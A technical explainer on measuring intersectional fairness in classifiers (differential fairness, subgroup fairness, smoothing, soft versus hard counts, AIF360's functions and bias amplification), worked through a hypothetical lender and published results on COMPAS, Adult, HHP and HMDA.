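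This reading of ε depends heavily on which outcomes one counts. The earlier lender approves 99% of men and 90% of women, which gives an ε of 2.30 and so allows a factor of 10. Men do only 1.1 times as well as women if approvals are all that matters, but women suffer ten times as much as men if one counts the harm of refusals. The privacy reading doesn't depend on this choice, because a refusal multiplies the odds that the applicant is a woman by ten.

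Both readings assume that the classifier's output is the final decision. Islam and colleagues point out that a judge who sees a risk score along with the rest of the case can depart from the score in biased ways, and the guarantees then no longer hold for the judge's decisions. They suggest treating the human and the software as one procedure and measuring ε on its decisions. If the lender's officers can overrule the classifier, this means auditing the loans people actually got.

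### Subgroup fairness and the weight of small groups

Differential fairness gives a group of twenty the same standing as a group of four hundred. Subgroup fairness, which Michael Kearns and colleagues introduced in 2018, does not. It takes the difference between a group's positive rate and everyone's, and multiplies it by the group's share of the population:

$$\left|P(M(x)=1) - P(M(x)=1 \mid g)\right| \times P(g) \;\le\; \gamma$$

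The group $g$ with the largest product determines γ. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) interprets the product as the difference between how often group membership and a positive prediction occur together and how often they would if they were independent. At the lender's overall approval rate of 42.7%, men of A would get about 171 approvals. They get 220, and the excess of 49 divided by the 920 applicants is 0.053. Women of B get 2 approvals instead of 8.5, and their shortfall of 6.5 divided by 920 is 0.007. So γ is 0.053, and the shortfall for women of B does not affect it.

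Suppose the classifier also refused the only two women of B it had approved. γ would rise only from 0.053 to 0.054, while ε would rise from 1.70 to infinity because the lowest approval rate would be zero. For a difference of two decisions, the change in γ seems too small and the change in ε too large.

Foulds and colleagues object to the weighting because it makes extreme treatment more acceptable when it affects few people. In their example, a classifier gives a positive prediction to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. γ is 0.175 if the minority is half the population but 0.007 if it is 1%, while ε is 2.08 in both cases. They accept subgroup fairness as a valid notion but argue that a measure meant to protect minorities shouldn't work this way. They also note that a utilitarian could defend the weighting, since reducing unfairness for a large group may do more good in total.

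The main argument for the weighting is that it reduces the effect of sampling error in small groups. The approval rate of 0.10 for women of B has a standard error of about 0.07, and multiplying by their 2% share reduces this to 0.0015. Kearns and colleagues proved that, with enough data overall, the weighted quantities in a sample will be close to their true values for all the groups considered. Foulds and colleagues' corresponding guarantee requires enough data in each group, which they describe as a drawback of removing the weight.

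The two approaches also have different purposes. Kearns and colleagues wanted to catch any subgroup that might be singled out for bad treatment, including those nobody had thought to list. With so many groups, most will have few members. Foulds and colleagues expect about 4 to 32 groups, and think that using even two or three attributes improves on using one. Němeček and colleagues criticize differential fairness when there are more attributes, because ε then mostly reflects the constant added to the counts to avoid zeros. They choose subgroup fairness partly for this reason, but concede that such methods neglect groups with little data and are therefore inadequate for reducing intersectional bias.

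Gohar and Cheng warn that limiting the groups to make computation efficient can reproduce the gerrymandering these methods are supposed to prevent. They describe a compromise called probabilistic fairness, which allows the disparity to exceed ε for at most a fraction δ of the population. The lender would be better served by two numbers, one for the size of the disparity and one for how many people it affects, than by γ or ε alone.

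Islam and colleagues computed both measures for COMPAS and Adult with different sets of attributes. (The two columns are on different scales, so only comparisons within a column make sense.)

| Dataset | Attributes | ε | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 0.10 | 0.0070 |
| COMPAS | Sex | 0.93 | 0.0656 |
| COMPAS | Race and sex | 1.32 | 0.0604 |
| Adult | Nationality | 0.22 | 0.0045 |
| Adult | Race | 0.92 | 0.0128 |
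| Adult | Sex | 1.03 | 0.0434 |
| Adult | Sex and nationality | 1.15 | 0.0431 |
| Adult | Race and nationality | 1.15 | 0.0163 |
| Adult | Race and sex | 1.75 | 0.0451 |
| Adult | All three | 1.98 | 0.0455 |

Adding an attribute never lowers ε, as the theorem guarantees. On COMPAS, the value for race and sex together exceeds the sum of the separate values, so adding up single-attribute results would understate the largest disparity. However, γ falls from 0.0656 to 0.0604 when race is added to sex, because splitting men and women by race produces smaller groups with smaller weights. It also falls slightly on Adult when nationality is added to sex. Islam and colleagues consider this a weakness of subgroup fairness. An evaluator can avoid the drop by also including the broad groups in the list, but must then check many more groups.

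They also trained neural networks with a penalty on either ε or γ, allowing accuracy on development data to drop by up to 5%. The networks trained without a penalty are the baseline. The table includes two larger datasets: HHP, which has records of about 171,000 patients, and HMDA, which has the mortgage applications mentioned earlier.

| Dataset | Penalty | Accuracy | ε | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
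| COMPAS | None | 67.1% | 0.743 | 0.034 |
| COMPAS | On ε | 67.2% | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| COMPAS | On γ | 66.0% | 0.249 | 0.003 |
| Adult | None | 83.1% | 1.591 | 0.042 |
| Adult | On ε | 79.5% | 0.305 | 0.007 |
| Adult | On γ | 79.8% | 0.733 | 0.001 |
| HHP | None | 84.3% | 1.791 | 0.022 |
| HHP | On ε | 80.1% | 0.210 | 0.004 |
| HHP | On γ | 81.3% | 1.164 | 0.007 |
| HMDA | None | 86.3% | 0.673 | 0.011 |
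| HMDA | On ε | 81.9% | 0.240 | 0.004 |
| HMDA | On γ | 85.1% | 0.436 | 0.002 |

Penalizing ε greatly reduced γ on all four datasets. Penalizing γ left a large ε on Adult and HHP, as one would expect if small groups stayed far from the rest. On COMPAS, the choice of penalty made little difference to either measure. On the mortgage data, penalizing ε reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, while penalizing γ reduced it by 1.2.

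### Choice of department

In the Berkeley case, applicants' choice of department explained the disparity in admissions. Islam and colleagues define differential fairness with confounders for cases like this. A confounder is a factor, such as department, that is related to both the group and the outcome. The evaluator computes ε separately within each department and takes the largest value as the result.

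They then state a theorem that if a procedure has a certain ε within every department, its overall ε is no larger. They conclude that if a university treats groups alike within departments, the privacy and utility guarantees also hold for its admissions as a whole, even when there is a Simpson's reversal.

A small example shows that the theorem is false. One department admits 80% of its applicants and another admits 20%, and each admits men and women at the same rate, so ε is zero within each department. If 80% of the men apply to the first department and 80% of the women apply to the second, with everyone else applying to the other department, then 68% of men and 32% of women are admitted overall, and ε is ln(68/32), or about 0.75.

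$$\text{men: } 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68 \qquad \text{women: } 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

Overall, ε is ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.754, although the theorem implies it should be zero. The guarantees also fail, because if equal numbers of men and women apply, someone who learns that an applicant got in can infer odds of more than 2 to 1 that the applicant is a man.

To find the mistake, let $a_c$ and $b_c$ be the admission rates of two groups in department $c$, and $p_c$ and $q_c$ the shares of each group that apply there. The proof begins with the correct ratio of overall rates, on the left, and replaces it with the expression on the right:

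$$\frac{\sum_c a_c\, p_c}{\sum_c b_c\, q_c} \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \frac{\sum_c \frac{a_c}{b_c}\, p_c}{\sum_c \frac{b_c}{b_c}\, q_c}$$

This step divides each term of the two sums by its own department's $b_c$. Since $b_c$ differs between departments, this can change the fraction's value, whereas dividing the top and bottom by the same number would not. In the example, the left side is 0.68/0.32, or 2.125, and the right side is 1. The step appears in Foulds and colleagues' appendix and again in Islam and colleagues' 2023 journal article.

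The Berkeley case was a reason to doubt the theorem. If the theorem were true, the overall disparity at Berkeley could not have been larger than the largest disparity within a department, and the choice of department could not have explained it. In the admissions example, where race takes the place of department, ε for gender is 0.66 within race 1 and 0.15 within race 2. The overall value of 0.233 is below the larger of these, so the example doesn't reveal the problem.

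The theorem would hold if it also required both groups to apply to the departments in the same proportions. Then $p_c$ equals $q_c$, and since no $a_c$ is more than $e^\epsilon$ times $b_c$, the same bound holds for the weighted sums. But this condition rules out the situation the confounder variant was meant for. The theorem also holds if one of the two groups has the same admission rate in every department, but that is hardly more realistic.

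A weaker version needs neither condition. Suppose no department's share of one group's applications is more than $e^\eta$ times its share of the other's. Then

$$\sum_c a_c\, p_c \;\le\; \sum_c e^{\epsilon} b_c \; e^{\eta} q_c \;=\; e^{\epsilon + \eta} \sum_c b_c\, q_c$$

so the overall ε is at most the largest departmental ε plus η. In the example η is ln 4, or 1.39, which is safely above 0.754. The bound is loose, but it includes the difference in people's choices, which the published theorem leaves out.

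The subset theorem still holds because it assumes that every group is compared with every other group. If department were another attribute, the evaluator would compare men in the first department with women in the second, which the confounder variant does not do. ε would then be ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, which bounds the overall value of 0.754.

A low ε within departments therefore means only that each department treats its own applicants alike. The overall ε also reflects where people applied, which may not have been a free choice. Islam and colleagues mention that gender discrimination varies by field and is a major factor in women's choice of college major. An evaluator who uses the confounder variant should also report the overall ε and the share of each group that applied to each department.

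## Estimating differential fairness from counts, with smoothing

Differential fairness is defined on probabilities, but an evaluator has only counts. The simplest estimate treats each group's observed rates as its probabilities. Foulds and colleagues call this empirical differential fairness (EDF), and it takes five steps:

1. List the intersectional groups that have at least one member in the data.
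2. Count how many people in each group got each outcome.
3. Divide each count by the size of the group.
4. For each outcome, take the log ratio of the rates for every pair of groups.
5. Keep the largest log ratio, ignoring its sign.

If $N_{y,s}$ is the number of people in group $s$ with outcome $y$, and $N_s$ is the size of the group, this amounts to

$$\epsilon = \max_{y,\,s_i,\,s_j} \left| \ln \frac{N_{y,s_i}}{N_{s_i}} - \ln \frac{N_{y,s_j}}{N_{s_j}} \right|$$

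For the lender's predictions, the first three steps give this table.

| Group | Approved | Refused | Approval rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men of A | 220 | 180 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Women of A | 111 | 189 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Men of B | 60 | 140 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Women of B | 2 | 18 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Four groups make six pairs, so two outcomes give twelve log ratios. The largest is ln(0.55/0.10) = 1.705 for approvals and ln(0.90/0.45) = 0.693 for refusals, both from comparing men of A with women of B. EDF is the larger of the two, 1.705. Without the twenty women of B, the largest log ratio would be ln(0.55/0.30) = 0.606.

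### Zero counts

Refusing the last two women of B as well would make ε infinite, because the log of a rate goes to minus infinity as the rate goes to zero. This happens whenever one group's rate for an outcome is zero, unless every group's rate is zero. EDF therefore can't distinguish a lender that refused 20 out of 20 women from one that refused 2,000 out of 2,000, although the second is far stronger evidence that the lender approves almost no women.

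Zero counts are common in small groups. If the true approval rate is 0.10, a group of 20 has a 12% chance of getting no approvals, and a group of 5 has a 59% chance. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) shows how quickly groups shrink in the Adult income data. When the data is divided by gender alone, the smaller group has 9,216 people. Adding nationality, recorded only as US or other, reduces the smallest group to 963, and then adding race reduces it to 5.

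### Adding imaginary people

Foulds and colleagues' remedy is smoothed EDF. It follows the same steps but replaces the rate in step 3 with

$$\frac{N_{y,s} + \alpha}{N_s + |\mathcal{Y}|\,\alpha}$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible outcomes and α is a positive constant. For approvals and refusals, $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is 2.

The formula comes from a Bayesian model, which starts with a belief about something unknown (the prior) and updates it with data. Here the unknowns are a group's true probabilities $\theta_y$ of each outcome. The prior is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1:

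$$p(\theta) \propto \prod_y \theta_y^{\alpha - 1}$$

If people's outcomes are independent given $\theta$, the counts follow a multinomial distribution, and their probability is proportional to $\prod_y \theta_y^{N_{y,s}}$. Multiplying the two gives the updated belief, called the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{counts}) \propto \prod_y \theta_y^{N_{y,s} + \alpha - 1}$$

This is another Dirichlet distribution, with $N_{y,s} + \alpha$ in place of α. The mean of a Dirichlet distribution for one outcome is that outcome's parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, as the textbook chapter *Hierarchical Models* states. The parameters here add up to $N_s + |\mathcal{Y}|\alpha$, so the mean is the smoothed rate. It is also the posterior predictive probability, which is the chance that the next member of the group gets outcome $y$, averaged over every $\theta$ in proportion to how plausible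 the data have made it:

$$P(\text{next} = y \mid \text{counts}) = \int \theta_y \, p(\theta \mid \text{counts})\, d\theta = \frac{N_{y,s} + \alpha}{N_s + |\mathcal{Y}|\,\alpha}$$

Adding α to each real count is like adding α imaginary approvals and α imaginary refusals to every group. With α = 5, women of B have 7 approvals among 30 people instead of 2 among 20, while men of A have 225 among 410 instead of 220 among 400. The table shows how this changes ε, and the last column covers the case where the classifier approves no women of B.

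| α | Approval rate, men of A | Approval rate, women of B | ε | ε if no woman of B gets a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.100 | 1.705 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.104 | 1.666 | 4.710 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.119 | 1.530 | 3.140 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.136 | 1.394 | 2.493 |
| 5 | 0.549 | 0.233 | 0.855 | 1.192 |

With α = 5, the ratio between the two groups' approval rates falls from 5.5 to about 2.4, although no decision has changed. Nearly all of the drop comes from the group of twenty, because the men's rate hardly moves.

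Smoothing makes the last column finite, but the values there depend mostly on α. When the count is zero, dividing a small α by ten adds about 2.3 to ε, and the data can't determine which α is right. The raw count, "none of 20 women approved", is more informative than any of these values.

### The pull is toward even odds

Let $C = |\mathcal{Y}|\alpha$ be the concentration, the total number of imaginary people in each group. The smoothed rate is then a weighted average of the observed rate and an even split between the outcomes:

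$$\frac{N_{y,s} + \alpha}{N_s + C} = \frac{N_s}{N_s + C}\cdot\frac{N_{y,s}}{N_s} \;+\; \frac{C}{N_s + C}\cdot\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}$$

With α = 5, the even split gets a third of the weight for women of B and about 2% for men of A. Smoothing moves small groups toward 0.50, or toward one third if there are three outcomes, rather than toward the rate in the whole population, which is 0.43 for the lender.

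The two targets are close for this lender, but not for one that approves few applicants. Suppose a classifier approves exactly 10% of each of the four groups, so EDF is zero. Smoothed EDF is 0.16 with α = 0.5 and 0.75 with α = 5. At α = 5, the smoothed approval rate is 0.11 for men of A and 0.23 for women of B, so smoothing has created a disparity in favor of women of B.

An outcome that nobody gets causes an even bigger problem. Suppose the lender's software could refer applications to a loan officer but never did. With three outcomes and α = 0.5, the smoothed referral rate is 0.5/401.5 for men of A and 0.5/21.5 for women of B. The log ratio is 2.93, which is larger than the one for approvals. It therefore determines ε, even though it reflects only the sizes of the two groups. An evaluator should leave such outcomes out.

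Smoothing can use a target other than an even split. The encyclopedia article *Additive smoothing* recommends using known rates from a control population when available, so that a group whose observed rate already equals the known rate keeps it. Adding ten imaginary people to each group at the strict lender's overall rate of 10% would leave ε at zero. For the original lender, the same method with the overall approval rate gives an ε of 0.96 instead of 0.855. But using the overall rate assumes that groups are alike until the data show otherwise, and the result is no longer smoothed EDF as Foulds and colleagues define it, so a report should say so.

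*Hierarchical Multinomial-Dirichlet model for the estimation of conditional probability tables* (2017) estimates all the rows of a table together, because estimates with a fixed Dirichlet prior are sensitive to the prior's parameters, as the lender's table illustrates. The method was developed for Bayesian networks, but a table of outcome probabilities for each group has the same form. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* likewise treats smoothed EDF as a "simple baseline" for regression models that use what is known about women to help estimate the rate for women of B.

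### Smoothing can break the subset theorem

With EDF, ε for broader groups is never larger than ε for the intersectional groups inside them, because a broad group's rate is an average of those groups' rates. Smoothed EDF does not guarantee this.

In an example with four races, each race has 10 men and 10 women, and 8 of the men and 2 of the women get a positive prediction. EDF is ln 4, or 1.39, for gender alone and for gender and race together. The next calculation uses α = 5.

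| Groups compared | Smoothed rate, men | Smoothed rate, women | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race: eight groups of 10 | 13/20 = 0.65 | 7/20 = 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Gender: two groups of 40 | 37/50 = 0.74 | 13/50 = 0.26 | 1.05 |

After smoothing, the ten imaginary people make up half of each group that had 10 real people but only a fifth of each group that had 40. The smoothed rate for all men is therefore not an average of the smoothed rates for men of each race, and the proof no longer applies. The failure can also happen when α is small. With α = 0.5, ε is 1.22 for gender and race together and 1.34 for gender alone.

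An evaluator who relies on the theorem could approve a classifier that should fail. If the limit on ε were 1, this classifier would pass for the intersectional groups when α = 5, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it also passes for gender.

Splitting the same people into smaller groups lowers ε again. Suppose a third attribute divides each group of 10 into two groups of 5, with 4 of every 5 men and 1 of every 5 women getting a positive prediction. With α = 5, ε falls to 0.41. A lender could seem fairer by recording more attributes. This is close to Němeček and colleagues' complaint that, with many attributes, ε mostly reflects the added constant.

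Smoothing the intersectional groups first and then adding up their smoothed counts would restore the theorem, since the rate for all men would again be an average. In this example, though, it would do so by lowering ε for gender to 0.62, further below the observed 1.39. It is better to compute smoothed EDF for every combination of attributes and report the largest value, which takes three calculations for two attributes and seven for three.

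### Choosing α and reporting it

Statisticians conventionally use several values of α. The R Documentation page for *entropy.Dirichlet*, a function that estimates frequencies in a similar way, lists 1/2 (Jeffreys' prior), 1 (Laplace's prior) and 1 divided by the number of outcomes, which is also 1/2 for yes-or-no decisions. It also lists a "minimax" choice, which divides the square root of the number of observations by the number of outcomes. Applied to each of the lender's groups separately, the minimax choice makes α about 2.2 for women of B and 10 for men of A, and gives an ε of 1.15. Across these conventional choices, the lender's ε ranges from 1.15 to 1.53.

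None of them is correct in general, but 0.5 is a sensible default for two outcomes. It removes infinite values without changing most groups' estimates much, and it makes results comparable with others that use the same default. Choosing a larger α requires a reason from outside the data. For a related model that mixes several concentrations, the course text *Example of belief over frequencies* suggests setting the prior's weight to about the same order of magnitude as the amount of data that earlier studies of similar populations showed to be enough. It also warns that a prior heavier than the data leads to nearly uniform probabilities, such as 50/50 for a yes-or-no outcome.

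It helps to compare the concentration with the size of the smallest group before computing anything. With α = 0.5, the prior has a weight of 1/21 in the smoothed rate for the twenty women of B. With α = 10, it has half the weight, and ε falls to 0.60, almost the same as the EDF with the women of B left out (0.61). When α is above 12.5, men of B have the lowest smoothed rate instead of women of B, so the evaluator would name the wrong group as worst off.

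Whoever chooses α should do so before seeing ε, because a lender who is free to choose afterwards can make almost any disparity look small. The same α should apply to the labels and the predictions if the evaluator is going to compare them, and to every classifier in a comparison. The report should then include:

- EDF without smoothing, even if it is infinite
- smoothed EDF with the chosen α, and with one smaller and one larger value
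- the pair of groups and the outcome that determine ε in each case
- the count of each outcome in each group

The counts matter most because anyone who has them can redo the calculation with another α. Foulds and colleagues' experiments section gives smoothed values for Adult and COMPAS without stating α, so readers can't tell how much of each value comes from the prior. In their admissions example, smoothing with α = 0.5 changes the value from 1.51 to 1.45, even though the smallest group has 80 applicants.

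Smoothed EDF still doesn't include a measure of its uncertainty. With α = 0.5, two approvals among 20 people give a smoothed rate of 0.119. About 24 approvals among 203 people give roughly the same rate, but the estimate from the larger group is far more reliable.

### Soft counts

All the counts so far are hard counts, which add up final decisions. Many classifiers first compute a probability for each outcome and then choose the likelier one. Soft counts add up these probabilities instead. The smoothed rate becomes

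$$\frac{\sum_{x \in s} P(y \mid x) + \alpha}{N_s + |\mathcal{Y}|\,\alpha}$$

where the sum covers everyone in group $s$. An applicant with a predicted probability of 0.6 adds 0.6 to the approvals and 0.4 to the refusals.

Foulds and colleagues introduced soft counts because both EDF and smoothed EDF can be unstable when a classifier gives nearly everyone the same outcome. If it approves only one of the 20 women of B, a tiny change in her predicted probability can change the hard count from one to zero, while the soft count would change only by the same tiny amount. They also needed soft counts for training. A learning algorithm improves a classifier by checking how a small adjustment would affect a penalty, and small adjustments usually leave hard counts unchanged.

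However, soft counts measure the classifier's predicted probabilities, not its decisions. Suppose the lender's classifier approves anyone with a predicted probability of at least 0.5. Among men of A, the 220 it approves have a probability of 0.6 and the 180 it refuses have 0.4. Among women of B, the two it approves have 0.6 and the other 18 have 0.3. The soft approval rates are 0.51 and 0.33. If the other groups' rates fall between these, ε is 0.44, compared with 1.705 from hard counts. The lower figure would be right if the lender approved each applicant at random with the predicted probability, but it is wrong here because the lender refuses all 18 women whose predicted probability is 0.3.

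Soft counts can also give a larger disparity than hard counts. If everyone in one group has an approval probability of 0.4 and everyone in another has 0.1, a classifier with a threshold above 0.4 refuses them all, but the soft approval rates differ by a factor of four. That difference would be useful to know before lowering the threshold.

In Foulds and colleagues' experiments, hard counts gave a higher ε than soft counts for all six classifiers on both datasets. Three of the classifiers are shown below. Training penalized any ε above 0 for the "parity" version and any ε above 0.223 for the "80% rule" version, with ε measured using soft counts.

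| Dataset | Classifier | ε, soft counts | ε, hard counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 1.646 | 2.115 |
| Adult | Parity | 0.428 | 1.602 |
| Adult | 80% rule | 0.379 | 1.676 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 0.773 | 0.897 |
| COMPAS | Parity | 0.180 | 0.207 |
| COMPAS | 80% rule | 0.281 | 0.671 |

Foulds and colleagues conclude that soft and hard counts give similar results, with higher estimates from hard counts. On the Adult dataset, the two differ more than this suggests. Training toward parity cut the soft ε by about three quarters but the hard ε by only a quarter. After training, the largest ratio between two groups was about 1.5 by soft counts but still about 5 by hard counts, because the training had mostly equalized the predicted probabilities and not the decisions.

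Soft counts can hide amplification. If the predicted probabilities are right on average in every group, each group's soft rate equals its positive rate in the labels, so the soft ε equals ε_data. The classifier then seems to add no bias, even if its threshold turns a modest gap in the probabilities into a large gap in the decisions. For a system that issues yes-or-no decisions, hard counts should therefore be the main result. Soft counts suit systems that pass on the probability itself, though the effect on people then depends on whoever acts on it.

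### Smoothed EDF in software

AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source toolkit for detecting and reducing bias in machine learning, measures differential fairness with the function `smoothed_edf`. The function takes labels, predictions and protected attributes, and returns one value of ε. Three parts of its documentation are easy to misread.

The first is the smoothing parameter. The function takes the concentration, not α, and the default is 1.0. With two outcomes, that makes α 0.5, which gives 1.530 for the lender's predictions. Setting α to 5 requires entering 10. Entering 5 would make α 2.5 and return 1.116 instead of 0.855. Entering 0 turns smoothing off.

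The function also ignores the true labels whenever it receives predictions, and returns only the ε of the predictions. Given only the labels, it returns their ε, which is 0.647 for the lender with the default setting. A separate function, `df_bias_amplification`, returns the difference between the two ε values.

The documented formula sums probabilities, as soft counts do, but the companion function for smoothed selection rates counts decisions (true and false positives). The predictions should be "estimated targets as returned by a classifier", so it is safest to supply decisions and compute soft counts separately.

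The documentation also leaves open whether the measure includes the unfavorable outcome. Foulds and colleagues' definition covers every outcome, but Oracle, whose fairness software offers the same measure, describes it as comparing only the probability of a positive label. With two outcomes, both versions are zero in the same cases, but other values can differ greatly. A small test shows which version a program computes. For two groups of 100 people, with 99 positive predictions in one and 90 in the other, and α = 0.5, the result is 1.95 if the program includes negative predictions and 0.09 if it doesn't.

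The other open point is how to treat a group with no members, such as a category that a form offers but nobody has chosen. EDF leaves it out. If a program includes it in smoothed EDF, its estimated approval rate is α/(2α), or one half. A simple test for this uses two groups of 1,000 people with 100 approvals each, plus a third, empty group. The result should be 0, and a value near 1.6 means that the program has counted the empty group.

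Survey weights should add up to the number of people observed, because the effect of smoothing depends on the size of the counts. If an analyst instead scales the weights of all 920 applicants to sum to 1, and the program smooths the weighted counts, the default concentration outweighs the data in every group, and the lender's ε drops from 1.530 to about 0.10.

A single value of ε also doesn't show which groups produced it. AIF360's `intersection` function computes any measure for each intersectional group and can return the group names, and Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* shows how to get a similar breakdown. With either breakdown, a reader can recompute ε by hand, which takes a few minutes for the lender's four groups.

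## Subtracting the data's differential fairness from the classifier's

Once an evaluator has ε for the labels and ε for the predictions, measuring amplification takes one subtraction. Foulds and colleagues call the result differential fairness (DF) bias amplification:

$$\text{DF bias amplification} = \epsilon_{\text{model}} - \epsilon_{\text{data}}$$

Since ε is the log of a ratio, the score is the log of the factor by which the largest ratio has grown. For the lender, the ratio between men of A and women of B grows from 2 to 5.5, a factor of 2.75, and ln 2.75 is 1.012. Smoothing changes both values of ε and therefore the score.

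| α | ε_data | ε_model | DF bias amplification | Growth of the largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.705 | 1.012 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.647 | 1.530 | 0.884 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 0.405 | 0.855 | 0.450 | 1.57 |

The score shrinks here because smoothing pulls the rates for women of B toward one half and moves their approval rate of 0.10 further than their label rate of 0.25. In other data, smoothing can create amplification. If half of each group had a positive label, the strict classifier that approves 10% of every group would score zero without smoothing and 0.75 with α = 5.

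A large α can also make the two values of ε come from different groups. With α = 10, men of B have the lowest smoothed rate in the lender's labels, while women of B have the lowest in the predictions. Subtracting one ε from the other gives 0.283, which isn't the amplification for either group.

### The AIF360 function

AIF360 computes the score with `df_bias_amplification`, which takes the labels, predictions and protected attributes of the same people. For the lender, it should return 0.884 with the default concentration and 0.450 with a concentration of 10.

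If the user doesn't name any protected attributes, the function uses all the ones stored with the labels. The choice of attributes affects the score. The lender's score is 0.884 for sex and ethnic group together but only 0.137 for sex alone.

The function returns only the difference. A score of 0.1 could mean that ε rose from 0 to 0.1 or from 2.0 to 2.1, so the user should also compute the two values separately with `smoothed_edf`. Contrary to the documentation, a lower score is not always better, as the lender's case will show.

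### Experiments on Adult and COMPAS

Foulds and colleagues tested whether training could prevent amplification. They used a small neural network with three hidden layers of 16 units each. On Adult it predicted income, and the groups combined race, gender and US or other nationality. On COMPAS it predicted reoffending, and the groups combined race and gender. (These networks are new classifiers, separate from the COMPAS risk score itself.)

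Training minimized the usual prediction error plus a penalty:

$$\text{error} + \lambda \max(0,\; \epsilon_{\text{model}} - \epsilon_1)$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and $\epsilon_1$ is the highest ε that goes unpenalized. Setting $\epsilon_1$ to 0 pushes the network toward parity, while setting it to ε_data penalizes only amplification. Each network trained for 500 rounds, the first 50 without the penalty.

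| Dataset | Unpenalized up to | Accuracy | Amplification, soft counts | Amplification, hard counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | No penalty | 83.9% | 0.266 | 0.210 |
| Adult | ε_data | 83.9% | 0.249 | 0.129 |
| Adult | 0.223 | 82.3% | −1.001 | −0.229 |
| Adult | 0 | 81.1% | −0.952 | −0.303 |
| COMPAS | No penalty | 70.0% | 0.233 | 0.351 |
| COMPAS | ε_data | 69.2% | −0.130 | 0.338 |
| COMPAS | 0.223 | 68.4% | −0.259 | 0.125 |
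| COMPAS | 0 | 68.6% | −0.360 | −0.339 |

The ordinary networks amplified bias on both datasets, by both soft and hard counts. The most important row is the COMPAS network trained not to exceed ε_data. It reduced bias by soft counts, scoring −0.130, but amplified it by hard counts, scoring +0.338, almost the same as the 0.351 of the network with no penalty. Because the penalty used soft counts, the network learned to make its probabilities more equal across groups, but its decisions remained nearly as unequal as they were without the penalty.

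Foulds and colleagues also trained two COMPAS networks with a penalty on subgroup fairness and got the same result. All five penalized COMPAS networks reduced bias when measured with soft counts, but four of the five amplified it when measured with hard counts.

They report that preventing amplification did not reduce accuracy on Adult, but the penalty had little effect there. The soft score fell only from 0.266 to 0.249, and the network still exceeded its limit.

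Subtracting each ordinary network's amplification from its ε gives the baseline, ε_data. For COMPAS it is about 0.54 by either count, but for Adult it is 1.380 by soft counts and 1.905 by hard counts. Labels are already 0 or 1, so the two ways of counting them should agree. They may differ because the definition allows ε_data to come from a model fitted to the data instead of from the labels directly. Because Adult's baseline is higher by hard counts, its amplification is lower by hard counts even though ε_model is higher (2.115 against 1.646).

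### Hospital and mortgage data

Islam and colleagues repeated the experiment on COMPAS and Adult and added the larger HHP and HMDA datasets. On HHP, the network predicted whether a patient's index of mortality risk was above zero, and on HMDA, whether a lender approved a mortgage. Small batches of training data often lack members of one or more intersectional groups, so for the larger datasets the researchers updated running estimates of each group's counts across batches.

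The scores below use soft counts on held-out data, and ε_data again comes from subtraction.

| Dataset | Groups | ε_data | Amplification, no penalty | Accuracy | Amplification, penalty above ε_data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 8 | 0.538 | 0.205 | 67.1% | −0.230 | 66.5% |
| Adult | 16 | 1.380 | 0.211 | 83.1% | −0.186 | 80.2% |
| HHP | 18 | 1.460 | 0.331 | 84.3% | −0.698 | 83.2% |
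| HMDA | 12 | 0.661 | 0.012 | 86.3% | −0.244 | 84.8% |

The ordinary network amplified bias most on HHP, where the largest ratio between two groups grew from 4.3 to 6.0. On HMDA, that ratio barely grew, from 1.94 to 1.96. This is only weak evidence that mortgage classifiers don't amplify bias, because soft counts can miss amplification in the decisions. Zou and Khern-am-nuai's mortgage model did widen the gap in its recommendations.

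The penalty for exceeding ε_data pushed every network's ε well below that limit. On HHP the largest ratio fell to 2.1, about half the ratio in the labels, even though the penalty is zero once ε reaches the limit. The way Islam and colleagues chose λ probably contributed. They took the value that gave the lowest ε on development data while reducing accuracy by at most 5%, which favors pushing ε below the limit. Someone who chose this penalty because they considered the disparities in the data legitimate would get a classifier that reduces those disparities anyway.

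Protecting a single group reduced amplification much less. Islam and colleagues trained another HHP network to equalize predictions between women aged 85 or over and everyone else. The ratio between the two groups' prediction rates improved from 50% to 62%, but amplification across all 18 groups fell only from 0.331 to 0.228.

### When the worst pair changes

The subtraction compares the largest disparity in the labels with the largest disparity in the predictions, which may be between different groups. Suppose three groups have positive rates of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.20 in the labels and 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 in the predictions. The largest ratio is 3 in both cases, so the score is zero even though the second group's positive rate fell by more than half.

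This contradicts the original guarantee by Foulds and colleagues that a classifier can multiply the data's disparity in expected utility between any two groups by at most $e^{\epsilon_{\text{model}} - \epsilon_{\text{data}}}$. Islam and colleagues repeat the claim for any utility function. In the example that factor is 1, so the disparity should not have grown for any pair. But if an approval is worth 1 and a refusal 0, the ratio of the first group's expected utility to the second's grew from 1.33 to 3, a factor of 2.25.

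The correct bound is looser. For any pair of groups and any outcome, let $d$ be the log ratio in the labels and $m$ the log ratio in the predictions. Since $|m|$ cannot exceed ε_model,

$$|m| - |d| \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{model}} - |d|$$

The right-hand side equals the published score only for a pair that was the furthest apart in the labels. For a pair with no disparity in the labels, $|d|$ is zero and the disparity can grow by a factor of up to $e^{\epsilon_{\text{model}}}$, which is 5.5 for the lender. The published expression holds for the largest ratio overall, but not for pairs in general.

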